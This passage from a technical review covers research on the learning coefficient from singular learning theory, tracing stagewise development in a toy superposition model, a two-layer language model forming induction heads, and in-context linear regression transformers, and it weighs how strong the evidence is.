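where the dot product Wⱼ·Wᵢ is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The loss is the average squared error, summed over the six outputs.

Four arrows of length 1, spaced at right angles, with zero biases, reproduce four features perfectly. The dot product of any two arrows is zero or negative, so ReLU removes all interference. The other two features get no arrow, and the network outputs zero for them. Each of these two features adds 1/18 to the loss, because it is active a sixth of the time and the average of μ² is 1/3. The square's total loss is 2/18, or about 0.111.

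With five arrows, neighbours are only 72° apart and interfere. In the best regular pentagon, the arrows have length 1.17, so a feature at full strength adds 0.42 to each neighbour's output. A bias of −0.28 cancels two thirds of that, but it also makes feature values below about 0.21 come out as zero. The hexagon stores all six features with longer arrows and a stronger negative bias, and it has the lowest loss of the shapes Chen and colleagues list.

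They proved that these polygons are critical points, where the loss has zero slope in every direction, so gradient descent slows down nearby. Their catalogue for six features contains 18 families. In some, an ignored feature has a positive bias, so the network outputs a constant for it. The best constant is the feature's average value, 1/12, which lowers the loss slightly. In others, a large negative bias on a corner of the square keeps that output at zero, so the network loses the feature. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) explains the regularity without using the coefficient. If the features use up all the capacity of the weight matrix, they must form arrangements that cover every direction equally, as regular polygons do, and such arrangements are stable under training.

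For the pentagon and the hexagon, the coefficient is half the number of directions in which the loss rises quadratically. The hexagon has 17 such directions out of 18, because rotating the whole figure changes no dot product, so its coefficient is 8.5. The pentagon has three more free directions than the hexagon, because the sixth feature's bias can be any negative number and its arrow can point anywhere as long as it is short enough. That leaves 14 directions and a coefficient of 7. If the sixth bias is positive, it has to be exactly 1/12 and the arrow has to have zero length, so the coefficient is 8.5 again.

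This method fails for the square because the second derivatives of the loss there depend on the direction of approach. The loss is therefore not analytic at that point, but the theory requires an analytic loss. Chen and colleagues have only estimates of the learning coefficient for squares in the six-feature network, though the losses below are exact.

| Shape | Loss | Derived coefficient | Estimated coefficient |
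|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.111 | none | 5.3 |
| Square with one positive bias | 0.104 | none | 5.8 |
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Pentagon with one positive bias | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

Where an exact value exists, the estimate is between 6% and 17% too high. To get this accuracy, the team chose the sampler's step size by hand for each group of shapes, over a hundredfold range, and discarded every walk in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. During training, they used one setting throughout because nobody can know which shape comes next. With that setting, the estimates for some very degenerate shapes were negative, although the ranking of the shapes stayed correct.

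The estimates in the table also used a very weak pull towards the starting point. A direction with a curvature of about 0.0002 counted for half its proper value. The accuracy of these estimates, like that of the estimates for deep linear networks, is therefore weak evidence about how accurate estimates are for language models.

The toy model's great advantage is that a drawing of the six arrows shows directly which features the network stores. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which tests a method for splitting networks into their mechanisms, uses the same model as a benchmark because the correct answer is known. That answer is one column of W per feature, and each column matters only when its feature is active. Researchers can track changes in the toy model by counting corners in the drawing, whereas in a language model they need a score to decide whether an attention head has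 become an induction head, and the choice of score can shift when the change appears to happen.

### From pentagon to hexagon in the posterior

The pentagon has the higher loss and the lower coefficient, so the free energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from it to the hexagon as data accumulate, at the point where

0.02055 · n = 1.5 · log n + 2.75.

The last term comes from the prior, which favours small weights. Chen and colleagues used a standard normal prior, so the term is the difference in half the squared length of the weight vector, which is 6.38 for the hexagon and 3.62 for the pentagon. The solution is n = 601. Without the prior term it would be about 445.

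To test the prediction, they sampled the posterior directly with a slower method that is practical for 18 weights. At each data-set size they generated ten data sets, drew 3,000 samples for each, and sorted the samples by the number of corners and positive biases. The most common shape changed from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700 data points.

Two smaller versions of the network also behaved as predicted. With four features, the square has zero loss and held most of the posterior at every dataset size. With five features, the posterior switched from the square to the pentagon. The square with a positive bias never had the largest share of the posterior, although its loss is lower than that of the plain square.

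The existence of the switch is better established than its position. Chen and colleagues write that the constant terms in the free energy are poorly understood, and they include only the prior's contribution. The likelihood printed in the paper also contains a factor of 1/2 that is missing from the loss used in the prediction. If the sampling code included this factor, the predicted switch would move to about 1,300 data points, so the code presumably leaves it out. The usable range of data-set sizes is also narrow. Below about 400 points the samples spread too widely to sort reliably, and at 4,000 most of the walks stayed in the shape where they started.

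### What gradient training does instead

Chen and colleagues started the network near a square, with a little noise, and trained it by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 data points. In seven of 30 runs with different random seeds, the network changed shape. Each time, the loss plateaued and then dropped, and the estimated coefficient jumped up as the loss fell. In another typical run, a square with one silenced corner and two positive biases turned into a square with one positive bias and then into a pentagon. A further 400 runs, started from random posterior samples, also plateaued at the losses of catalogued shapes.

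After the pentagon, the posterior moves to the hexagon, but training moved to the pentagon with one positive bias. Chen and colleagues never saw training go from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though at 1,000 data points, the amount used in training, the formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon over the plain pentagon. By the same formula, the pentagon with a positive bias overtakes the plain one only at about 1,600 points, where the hexagon outweighs both by more than 100 million to one.

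A Bayesian posterior can shift probability between distant regions of parameter space, but gradient descent has to move through the parameters in between. Chen and colleagues suggest that the pentagon and the hexagon may be far apart or separated by a region of high loss. Turning the pentagon into a hexagon requires all five arrows to lengthen and move closer together to make room for a sixth, while the step that training took changes only the weights of the feature that the pentagon ignores.

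They therefore propose a weaker claim than a shared order of events, called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever training moves from one shape to another, the second also overtakes the first in posterior probability at some point as the amount of data grows, though a third shape may be more probable than both at that point. Since the loss falls in training, such a switch generally requires the coefficient to rise, and its estimate did rise in every observed transition. The analysis was inconclusive for two transitions among the most degenerate squares, because the predicted switches come at so few data points that their existence depends on the poorly known constants.

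The hypothesis also implies that, if the transitions follow the order of the Bayesian switches, each should lower the loss by less per unit of added coefficient than the one before. The figures in the table fit this. The loss falls by about 0.03 per unit from the square with a positive bias to the pentagon, and by about 0.005 per unit in the next step.

These results are a weak test, because lower loss goes with a higher coefficient almost everywhere in the catalogue, so nearly any move that lowered the loss would have passed. *Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition*, a plain-language account of the work, argues that falling loss can't be the whole explanation, since training often skips shapes with intermediate losses. This skipping suggests that some moves are easier than others, but not that the coefficient determines which ones. Researchers would also have found the same stages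 in this model without the coefficient, because the drop in the loss is visible by itself.

The timing of the transitions cannot yet be predicted. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 60 toy models to test whether the logarithm of the time between two transitions depends linearly on the change in free energy. The fitted line sloped upwards, but it sloped downwards when a cruder method was used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada calls the experiment inconclusive. The idea comes from the chemistry of reaction rates, where the waiting time depends on the height of the barrier between two states. That height cannot be worked out from the difference in free energy between the start and the end, and Lakkapragada's proposed next step is a way to estimate it.

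### Other data and other seeds

Neubauer and Assis reproduced the results of Chen and colleagues and then trained 4,000 networks, with 200 seeds for each of ten levels of sparsity and two starting points. Solutions with lower loss generally had higher estimated coefficients, and the runs again clustered at distinct loss levels. Their features are either on or off. With such data, a hexagon with arrows of length √2 and biases of −1 reproduces any single active feature perfectly: its own output is 2 − 1 = 1, and that of each neighbour is 1 − 1 = 0. (With the continuous values that Chen and colleagues used, this hexagon would have a loss of 0.083, worse than their pentagon.)

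Runs that started from a noisy square still rarely found the hexagon. Often a feature that began with a short arrow and a large negative bias stayed inactive throughout training. In a few extra runs, Neubauer saw hexagons more often with a learning rate ten times larger. The training settings, as well as the loss landscape, may therefore partly explain why hexagons were missing from the earlier experiments, but the difference in data makes this uncertain.

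A forum post from 2026 reports a more sceptical test. Its author trained the toy model with 20 seeds at a sparsity of 0.7 and looked for a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix from about 1.81 to 2.00. Effective rank measures how evenly the arrows use the two dimensions, and 2 means they use both equally. Only about a quarter of the runs had a clear plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the estimated coefficient was consistently higher at the jump than at random moments. However, the features had emerged much earlier, around step 700, so the rise in the coefficient accompanied the late jump, not the emergence of the features.

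The author then repeated the training at other levels of sparsity. At 0.3, where features are active more often, the network stores exactly two features, one per dimension, with no superposition and no jump. The coefficient still drifted about three times as much as at 0.7, although it should have stayed fairly steady if it moved only when such structure formed. The author concludes that drift in the coefficient mostly reflects general changes during training and isn't enough by itself to show that a circuit is forming.

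That conclusion holds for drift, the overall movement of the estimate, but it applies only partly to the work of Chen and colleagues, who compared separate plateaus. A large drift can occur with or without clear plateaus. The two tests also looked for different events. Every regular polygon uses both dimensions equally, so a change from a square to a pentagon would leave the effective rank at 2. The shares of runs with a transition are similar, about a quarter here and seven out of 30 in the earlier work, but they do not confirm each other because they count different events.

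The comparison between sparsities also has problems. Neubauer and Assis advise comparing estimates only at the same sparsity. When features are active more often, the same error in the weights raises the loss more, which can enlarge both the estimate and its drift. A slope that shrinks early in training can also add to the drift. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network still has to learn the two features it keeps, so this is not a case in which nothing forms. According to the theory, learning them should raise the coefficient.

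The post is one author's work, but it shows that the estimate can rise without a jump in rank, and that a single well-chosen run can mislead readers about how regular these transitions are. A closer test of the stages would look for plateaus in the coefficient at both levels of sparsity, over many seeds, and compare each plateau with a drawing of the arrows.

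## A two-layer language model and the induction circuit

The solutions of even a small language model can't be drawn like the six arrows of the toy autoencoder, so Hoogland and colleagues compared the coefficient with separate measurements, each of which detects one skill or one kind of attention head. Their language model has two attention layers with eight heads each, and no MLP layers, which alternate with attention in most transformers. An induction circuit needs at least two attention layers.

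The model has 3,355,016 weights and reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Its vocabulary is a version of the one used by GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, cut down to 5,000 tokens. Many common words are therefore split into several tokens, such as "Linux" into "L", "in" and "ux". The team trained the model for 50,000 steps, with 100 passages per step, on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The learning rate stayed constant, so a change in it cannot explain a plateau.

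They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and mostly analysed every tenth one. On each of these, they ran 20 random walks of 200 steps, with nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, the settings Lau and colleagues used in their test on a small language model. The full curve took about 200 hours on a single processor, while training had taken about six. At these settings, the pull towards the checkpoint takes effect within a few dozen steps and keeps a weight within about 0.1 of its starting value along a flat direction. The measurement is therefore local because the pull is strong, whereas in the largest deep linear networks it was local because the walks were short.

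The walks at every checkpoint used the same sequence of batches and the same random noise, which makes neighbouring estimates easier to compare. When the noise varied between checkpoints, the curve kept its overall shape but became rougher, mainly towards the end of training.

### From a curve to stages

Hoogland and colleagues place a stage boundary wherever the curve of estimated coefficients has a plateau. They fit a smooth curve through the estimates with a Gaussian process, calculate its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step, and mark the checkpoints where the slope is zero. Where the curve flattens without becoming completely level, they accept a slope within a chosen tolerance of zero, provided that it is closer to zero there than just before and just after. Without that condition, one nearly flat stretch would produce several boundaries.

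The slope with respect to the logarithm is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, so a rise of 0.001 per step counts as a slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 10 at step 10,000. The team chose this scale because the coefficient, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on, and slow changes late in training would otherwise look like plateaus.

The result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and the choice between ordinary and logarithmic time. Once these are set, the procedure finds the stages without further judgement. For the language model it found five, labelled LM1 to LM5.

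| Stage | Training steps | Change in estimated coefficient | Change in loss (nats) | What other measurements found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | +26.4 | −2.33 | Prediction from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | +22.5 | −1.22 | Use of position; common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −1.57 | −0.18 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | +8.62 | −0.40 | Induction heads form; later tokens become easier to predict |
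| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | +1.77 | −0.34 | Nothing significant |

Two of the four boundaries inside the run, at steps 6,500 and 8,500, are turning points. The coefficient starts falling at the first and rising again at the second, so the slope has to pass through zero at both. At steps 900 and 17,000 the coefficient rises both before and after. These boundaries are slow points on a rising curve, and whether the rule finds them can depend on the tolerance. The turning points are more sensitive to smoothing. LM3, the stage between them, is only 0.27 wide on the logarithmic scale, compared with 2.0 for LM2, and heavy enough smoothing would flatten the dip there.

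The boundaries in the language model are not clearly visible in the loss, unlike the transitions in the toy autoencoder. If these boundaries correspond to real changes, the coefficient could help detect changes that the loss does not clearly show.

### Pairs of tokens, then common words

The simplest useful thing a language model can learn is which token tends to follow which. For example, "ll" often follows "te", and "le" almost always follows "strugg". These pairs are called bigrams. To measure how closely the model's predictions matched bigram frequencies, Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data, then calculated the cross-entropy between those frequencies and the model's predictions at 5,000 random positions. A low cross-entropy means the model predicts much as it would from bigrams alone.

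The score reached its minimum at around step 900, the end of LM1, only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. It then rose as the model began to take earlier tokens into account. The minimum is good evidence for the boundary because it occurs at a particular step, which one can compare with the timing of the plateau. A score that only improves during a stage is much weaker evidence for where the stage should end.

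The plateau may be distinct partly because the vocabulary is small. Hoogland and colleagues point out that each bigram is rarer when the vocabulary is larger, so the plateau might be less distinct in a model with a normal vocabulary.

What the estimate measures this early in training is also somewhat uncertain. Cai's calculation for a tilted plane implies that, at these sampler settings, a gradient of length g lowers the estimate by 4.7·g². If the gradient shrank from 2 to 0.5 during LM1, that alone would raise the estimate by about 18, two thirds of the observed rise. This effect would also level off once the model had finished learning bigrams. The agreement at step 900 therefore supports the claim that training slows down at this point, but it doesn't show how much of the earlier rise comes from a loss of degeneracy.

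Hoogland and colleagues write that it is surprising for the method to work at all far from a local minimum, but that their estimates were stable throughout training when the pull was strong enough. They speculate that the estimator may in effect be measuring a surface other than the loss, where the current weights are at a critical point, though nobody has worked out what that surface would be.

To predict from longer sequences, the model needs to know the order of the tokens. It can get this from its positional embedding, a set of learned numbers for every position in the text. The team replaced these numbers with zeros and measured the loss at 13 positions, from the 1st to the 1,000th. The replacement made no noticeable difference at any of them until the end of LM1, but made the predictions worse from then on. The bigram minimum also falls at this boundary, but on the LM1 side.

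The team took its list of common longer sequences from the full vocabulary of GPT-2, which was built by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of tokens. A word that is one token for GPT-2 but three for the small model, such as "Linux", is therefore likely to be a common three-token sequence. For each length n, the team took 1,000 such sequences and divided the model's loss at position n in ordinary text by its loss on the last token of the common sequences. This score rises when the model improves more on common sequences than on ordinary text of the same length. During LM2, the score rose to several times its baseline of 1 for sequences of three and four tokens.

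In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, the first preprint of the study, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this one natural next step after bigrams and do not rule out others. For example, the model could also have been learning skip-trigrams, which predict a token from the current one and an earlier one. The team looked for suitable measurements after finding the boundaries, so the n-gram score shows that the model learned common words during LM2, but it is weak evidence that learning them raised the coefficient by 22.5.

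### The circuit itself

They had less freedom in choosing how to detect the induction circuit, because Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had described its formation in 2022 and had already defined most of the scores needed.

The previous-token score measures how much of a head's attention goes to the token immediately before the current one. This score rose for two first-layer heads during LM3 and LM4.

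To find induction heads, the team generated 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens in which one token occurs twice. The prefix-matching score measures how much a head at the second occurrence attends to whatever came after the first. It rose during LM4 for two heads in the second layer. (The appendix of the published paper describes the score as attention to the first occurrence itself, which is not what an induction head does. The preprint gives the usual definition, so this is probably a slip in the text.)

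The third score measures a behaviour, in-context learning, which is the ability to improve at a task by using information in the text, without any change in the weights. Hoogland and colleagues measured it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over 100,000 passages. A more negative number means the model gains more from a long context, but not necessarily that it predicts later tokens well. The number fell during LM4, as the induction heads formed. In one sample text, the model got better at completing the name "Dursley" once it had already appeared.

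This is the best match in the language-model experiment. The scores rise in the order the mechanism requires its parts. All three change between steps 6,500 and 17,000, and the rule for setting those two boundaries used only the coefficient.

Inside that interval, the stages match the development of the heads less closely. The boundary at step 8,500 separates LM3, which the team associates with previous-token heads, from LM4, which they associate with induction heads. But the previous-token scores keep rising through LM4, so the first-layer heads are still forming when LM3 ends. The preprint described boundaries as the points at which certain structures finish forming, which doesn't hold for this boundary.

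The start of the circuit is even harder to match to a stage. Attention heads pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. Two heads compose when one reads from the part of the stream that the other writes to. Hoogland and colleagues measured composition from the weights and found that the heads that later form the circuit begin to compose near the start of LM2, more than 5,000 steps before their attention patterns change. They conclude that the foundations of the circuit are in place before any measurable change in the model's attention or output.

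The circuit formed in LM3 and LM4 if measured by attention, but it began forming in LM2 if measured by composition, while the model was also learning to use positions and common words. No plateau in the coefficient separates these developments. Some other first-layer heads also started attending to the previous token during LM2, perhaps because that helps with common words. A single coefficient for the whole network can't show how much each of these changes contributed. Measuring the coefficient for one head at a time, as the same group did later, is one way to separate their contributions.

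### A fall that theory doesn't explain

During LM3 the estimated coefficient fell by 1.57. Divided by nβ, this is a drop of only 0.07 nats in the average rise in loss along the walks, in a stage where the model's own loss improved by 0.18. Hoogland and colleagues interpret the fall as an increase in degeneracy and suggest that it may be related to the interaction between heads. They have not identified the weights involved and leave that question to mechanistic work.

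The free energy formula is of little help here, because LM3 involves no trade-off between loss and coefficient like the one in the toy autoencoder. The plateau at step 6,500 has both a higher loss and a higher estimated coefficient than the one at step 8,500, so a Bayesian learner governed by the two main terms of the free energy would prefer the later plateau with any amount of data. If the estimates are right, the network must have stopped at the earlier plateau first because of the path that gradient descent takes, or because of terms that the formula leaves out.

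Hoogland and colleagues make the same point more generally. The theory of deep linear networks does not account for simplification either, since it describes only growing complexity. Such stages are possible in principle, because a lower coefficient at constant loss would reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of them an open problem. Experiments offer some precedent for a fall in complexity. Angelica Chen and colleagues, who were not involved in the autoencoder work, reported in 2024 that two other measures of complexity rose sharply and then fell in a language model when its attention heads began to follow syntax.

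### The long last stage

LM5 takes up two thirds of the training run. The loss falls by 0.34 nats in that time, nearly twice as much as in LM3, yet the team found no significant change in structure or behaviour. They do not claim to have found every development, and they expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages. A long stretch without a plateau therefore doesn't mean the network has stopped learning.

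The loss fell by 0.088, 0.054 and 0.046 nats per unit of added coefficient in LM1, LM2 and LM4, but by 0.19 in LM5. Chen and colleagues derived that this ratio declines from one transition to the next when transitions follow the order of Bayesian switches, so LM5 does not fit the pattern, and neither does LM3. This is a further reason to treat the analogy with Bayesian switches as loose for this model, but a weak one, because the estimates are noisy late in training and the coefficient's rise of 1.77 in LM5 could easily be off by a factor of two.

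### What five seeds establish

The preprint relied on a single training run of the language model. For the published version, Hoogland and colleagues compared five runs that differed in initial weights and batch order. To save compute, they used fewer walks per checkpoint in the additional runs. LM1 to LM4 appeared in every run. In three of the five, the procedure split LM5 into further stages, but the team draws no conclusions from these extra stages because of the noise.

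The sequence of two rises, a fall and another rise is therefore reproducible for this architecture, vocabulary and data. This matters most for LM3, because a dip of 1.57 in one run could have been an accident of initialisation or smoothing, but that is much less likely across five runs.

The comparison covers only the loss and the coefficient. The evidence on bigrams, positions and heads comes from the original run, so the five seeds strengthen the case for the stages more than the case for matching them to mechanisms. A natural next test would compare timing across runs. If the plateau at step 8,500 comes later with one seed than with another, the induction heads should form later by a similar amount. Such agreement across a few dozen seeds would be unlikely to be a coincidence, whereas in a single run any two changes within the same few thousand steps will appear to match.

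The order in which the model learns its skills is better supported than the position of the boundaries between stages. Olsson and colleagues had found a similar progression across trained models of increasing depth, where a model without attention layers learns bigrams and a model with one layer learns skip-trigrams. Edelman and colleagues saw a similar progression in 2024 in transformers trained on artificial sequences. Neither study used the coefficient. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that their stages are universal, and they present the language model and a companion model trained on regression problems as two case studies.

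### From "drives" to "and"

The team's conclusions from these measurements have changed more than the measurements themselves. The February 2024 preprint claimed that in-context learning emerges "in discrete developmental stages". It described its main contribution as two methods for finding such stages and evidence that they are real. The title borrowed an image from the biologist Conrad Waddington, who in 1957 pictured a developing cell as rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. An accompanying forum post, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, compared the stages to the steps by which embryonic stem cells become specialised. It argued that stages in neural networks should be unsurprising because the same mathematics can describe both processes.

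Besides the coefficient, the preprint used a method called essential dynamics, which is based on the network's outputs rather than its weights. At each checkpoint, the team recorded the outputs on a fixed set of inputs as one long list of numbers. They found the three directions in which these lists varied most over training, which together accounted for 78% of the variance, and plotted the network's path along them. They searched the smoothed path for sharp turns and for places where it seemed to orbit a fixed point. They used the term "form" for cases where such features coincided in all the two-dimensional views of the path.

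The language model had two forms, at steps 7,000 and 17,700. These were close to the boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000, but the boundaries at 900 and 8,500 had no matching form. Hoogland and colleagues took the two near matches as corroboration. This evidence was useful because it came from the network's outputs and so didn't share the sampler's weaknesses, but the forms matched only two of the four boundaries, each several hundred steps late. Olsson and colleagues had previously noticed the same turn as in the earlier form in the paths of models with up to 13 billion weights.

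The team later removed this material and developed it in a separate paper, so the published evidence for the language model's stages comes from the coefficient and the independent scores.

The wording of the claim changed several times in the meantime. Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues wrote in a summer 2024 workshop paper, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, that internal structure develops "in tandem with" changes in the local geometry of the loss. A revised preprint in February 2025 made the strongest claim in its title, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. When the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepted the paper that summer, the title had "and" in place of "Drives". In the published abstract, Hoogland and colleagues call their finding "suggestive evidence that degeneracy and development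 are linked", and in the discussion they leave it to future work to establish a causal connection. A note in the final version mentions the removal of essential dynamics but gives no reason for the new title.

The experiment supports the claim that the coefficient and the heads change together, but it does not establish that one change causes the other. Hoogland and colleagues measured both during ordinary training runs and did not alter the degeneracy to see whether the heads would then form earlier, later or not at all. Their curves would look the same if the formation of the heads had changed the loss landscape around the network, or if both changes had happened because the model ran out of easy improvements at one level of complexity and moved to the next.

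## A transformer that learns linear regression from its context

Alongside the language model, Hoogland and colleagues studied a transformer with 51,717 weights that learns to solve regression problems. Statisticians know the best possible predictions for these problems, with or without examples to learn from, so it is easier to tell what the network has learned at each point in training. The coefficient fell by 56 over 280,000 steps, more than half of the training run, whereas in the language model it dipped by 1.57 over 2,000 steps.

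### Eight examples of a hidden rule

Each problem has a hidden rule t, a list of four random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The network reads up to eight examples of the rule. Each example pairs an input x, four more random numbers, with an output y, the dot product t·x plus noise with a variance of 0.125. The network has to predict each y from its x and the examples before it. Every problem has a new rule, so memorising rules doesn't help, and the network has to infer each one from its context.

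Without examples, the best prediction is zero, since t·x is as likely to be negative as positive. The average squared error is then 4.125, of which 4 comes from the unknown rule and 0.125 from the noise. Four examples would be enough to work out the four unknown numbers if there were no noise. Because there is noise, further examples still help, but less than the first four.

The network has two layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP. The team trained it for 500,000 steps on 256 new problems per step and estimated the coefficient at 190 checkpoints with ten random walks of 5,000 steps each. The plateau rule used for the language model divided training into five stages.

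| Stage | Training steps | Change in estimated coefficient | What other measurements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | +21.4 | Predictions close to zero, whatever the context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −12.3 | Worse predictions for large inputs; collapse of weights in the final layer normalisation |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −44.1 | Collapse spreads to earlier layers |
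| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | +3.56 | Nothing significant |

All five stages appeared in each of five runs with different seeds, and the curves varied little. The rise in LR5 is smaller than the noise in the estimates, whose standard deviation across seeds averaged 4.2, so it is safer to call this stage flat.

### From predicting zero to using the examples

During LR1 the predictions shrink towards zero. Their mean square reaches a minimum of about 0.1, less than the variance of the noise, slightly after step 1,000. Like the bigram minimum in the language model, this is a distinct event close to a stage boundary. In both cases the network has learned the best prediction that ignores the context.

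In-context learning, the ability to use the examples, appears in the first half of LR2, but the end of that stage is harder to match to this skill. The network improves on the early examples first and temporarily gets worse on the later ones. At around step 23,000, the improvement in its predictions between the fourth and the eighth example stops growing, while the improvement between the first and the fourth keeps growing until the end of training. Neither measure changes noticeably at step 40,000, when LR2 ends. However, a contraction inside the network begins in the second half of LR2. The embedding, which turns each input into the list of 64 numbers the layers work on, almost stops using one of its five directions.

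### What collapses while the coefficient falls

In LR3 and LR4 the network keeps improving on typical problems but becomes more fragile. Hoogland and colleagues tested it on inputs with a larger variance than in training. Between steps 75,000 and 130,000, its predictions got worse for inputs with more than about three times the training variance. This decline ends close to the boundary at 126,000 but starts well after the one at 40,000. The network kept improving, however, on rules with unusually large numbers.

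The clearest internal change is in layer normalisation, which rescales the list of numbers at each position to have mean zero and variance one, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. In LR3 and LR4, a large fraction of the weights in the final layer normalisation go to zero, so the prediction depends on only a handful of entries. In LR4, weights also go to zero in earlier layers, especially in the normalisation before the first attention layer. Some attention heads also develop fixed patterns, such as always attending to the previous token. Training used no weight decay or other explicit penalty on large weights, so the collapse of the weights to zero must come from the training algorithm or the architecture.

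Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in the coefficient, and counting constraints shows how it could. Suppose the next matrix sends a normalised entry to r outputs, ignoring biases. Before the collapse, the network's behaviour fixes r products, each the layer-normalisation weight times one matrix weight, and these contribute up to r/2 to the coefficient. After the collapse, the r matrix weights can take any value as long as the layer-normalisation weight stays at zero, which contributes only 1/2. With 64 outputs, the collapse of one entry could lower the coefficient by as much as 31.5.

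By the same count, the collapse in the final layer normalisation has no direct effect on the coefficient. The prediction is a single number, so r is 1 and the contribution is 1/2 both before and after. The effect has to come indirectly, from earlier weights that write to the ignored entries and now influence the prediction only through the rescaling. Since the collapse is most complete in this layer, where its direct effect is smallest, its spread to earlier layers in LR4, when the coefficient falls fastest in total, may matter more.

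The argument also requires the weights to reach exactly zero, but in the intermediate layers they only become small. Hoogland and colleagues do not know how much of the coefficient's fall the collapse explains. The learning rate is another possible cause, because it rose until step 250,000 and then fell. Lau and colleagues had found lower estimates in image classifiers trained with higher learning rates, and here the coefficient fell for most of the time the learning rate was rising and levelled off later. The learning rate peaked inside stage LR4 rather than at a boundary between stages, which is evidence against a simple connection, but only a run with a constant learning rate could rule out the learning rate as a cause.

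### Why the falls are a problem for the theory

Together, the two falls in the coefficient reverse a third of its earlier rise. The loss also decreases during these falls, as it does in LM3, the only stage in which the language model's coefficient falls. The free energy formula therefore does not explain why the network passed through the more complex state first.

Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the collapse may occur because the formula favors more degenerate solutions among those with equal loss, but they add that an ideal Bayesian learner would not have settled on the less degenerate solution in the first place. Larsson derived a process that is closer to what happens here, in which the network drifts towards lower coefficients along a set of equally good settings. But that process assumes constant loss and uniform noise, whereas this network was still improving under Adam, whose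 steps differ from weight to weight.

Estimation error seems unlikely to explain falls this large. The slope effect that Cai described could have produced them only if the slope had grown for 280,000 steps while the loss was improving.

### What the loss and the curvature already showed

Two of the four boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 40,000, are clearly visible in the loss. The coefficient added the other two, at 126,000 and 320,000, and the direction of change between them. The direction is probably more valuable, because the last 460,000 steps look like slow refinement from the loss alone, and a researcher would have no reason to look for collapsing weights.

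The two added boundaries have some independent support. Near the first, the predictions for large inputs stop deteriorating and the collapse begins to spread. After the second, performance on unusual inputs stays roughly constant. But the boundary at 126,000 is only a slow point between two falls, so it is sensitive to the chosen tolerance.

Hoogland and colleagues also checked whether ordinary curvature would have revealed the same stages. They estimated the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which adds up the curvatures in all directions, and its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Early in LR2, the curvature rose together with the coefficient. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the coefficient was still rising, and from about step 120,000 it rose while the coefficient was falling. The Hessian statistics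 revealed only one of the four boundaries, probably the one at step 126,000.

This shows that the coefficient measures more than curvature. Large eigenvalues dominate both Hessian statistics, while the coefficient also depends on the many nearly flat directions. The comparison is weaker evidence that the coefficient is better at finding stages, because it treats the coefficient's own boundaries as the correct answer. The curvature turns at step 20,000, close to step 23,000, when the network stopped gaining more from its later examples. No plateau in the coefficient marks that change. A fair test would compare both measures with developments that researchers had established beforehand.

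### A general solution that gives way to a specialised one

The network had nothing to memorise because every problem used a new rule. If the training data contain only a limited number of rules, a network can also do well by memorising them instead of working out each rule from the examples. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied the competition between these two strategies in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). They trained larger transformers, with 2.65 million weights, on problems with eight unknown numbers and 16 examples. Each network's training problems used a fixed set of M rules, and M, the task diversity, ranged from 1 to 32,768 across networks. One further network was trained on unlimited new rules.

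The general strategy is ridge regression, which fits a rule to the examples and pulls it slightly towards zero. The specialised strategy takes a weighted average of the M known rules, weighting each by exp(−E/(2σ²)), where E is the rule's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. For example, consider a problem with one unknown number and a noise variance of 0.125, where the training set contains only the rules 1.2 and −0.5 and the network has seen the example x = 1, y = 1. Ridge regression estimates the rule as 1/1.125, or 0.89. In the specialised strategy, the two rules have squared errors of 0.04 and 2.25 and therefore weights of 0.85 and 0.0001, so the estimate is practically 1.2.

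For any finite M, the specialised strategy gives the lowest possible error on the training distribution, but it does badly on rules outside the set. The error on new rules therefore shows which strategy a network is following. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues found that trained networks specialise when M is small and generalise when it is large. In 2024, Panwar and colleagues noticed that at intermediate values of M, a network first approaches ridge regression and then moves away from it.

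Carroll and colleagues reproduced this for M between 16 and 128. The error on new rules fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network specialised. The turning point came later with more rules, at step 2,570 for 16 rules, 3,180 for 32 and 14,700 for 128. With four rules or fewer the networks specialised directly, and with 362 or more they approached ridge regression and stayed there.

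They also applied essential dynamics, the output-based method from the first preprint on the language model, to problems with a single rule shared by all the training sets. This revealed an axis that separates the two strategies, although the team had not specified either. As M increased, the networks' paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning away. This kind of analysis can produce turns even from random motion, so the team relied on the turns only because they matched the error on new rules.

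### Loss against complexity

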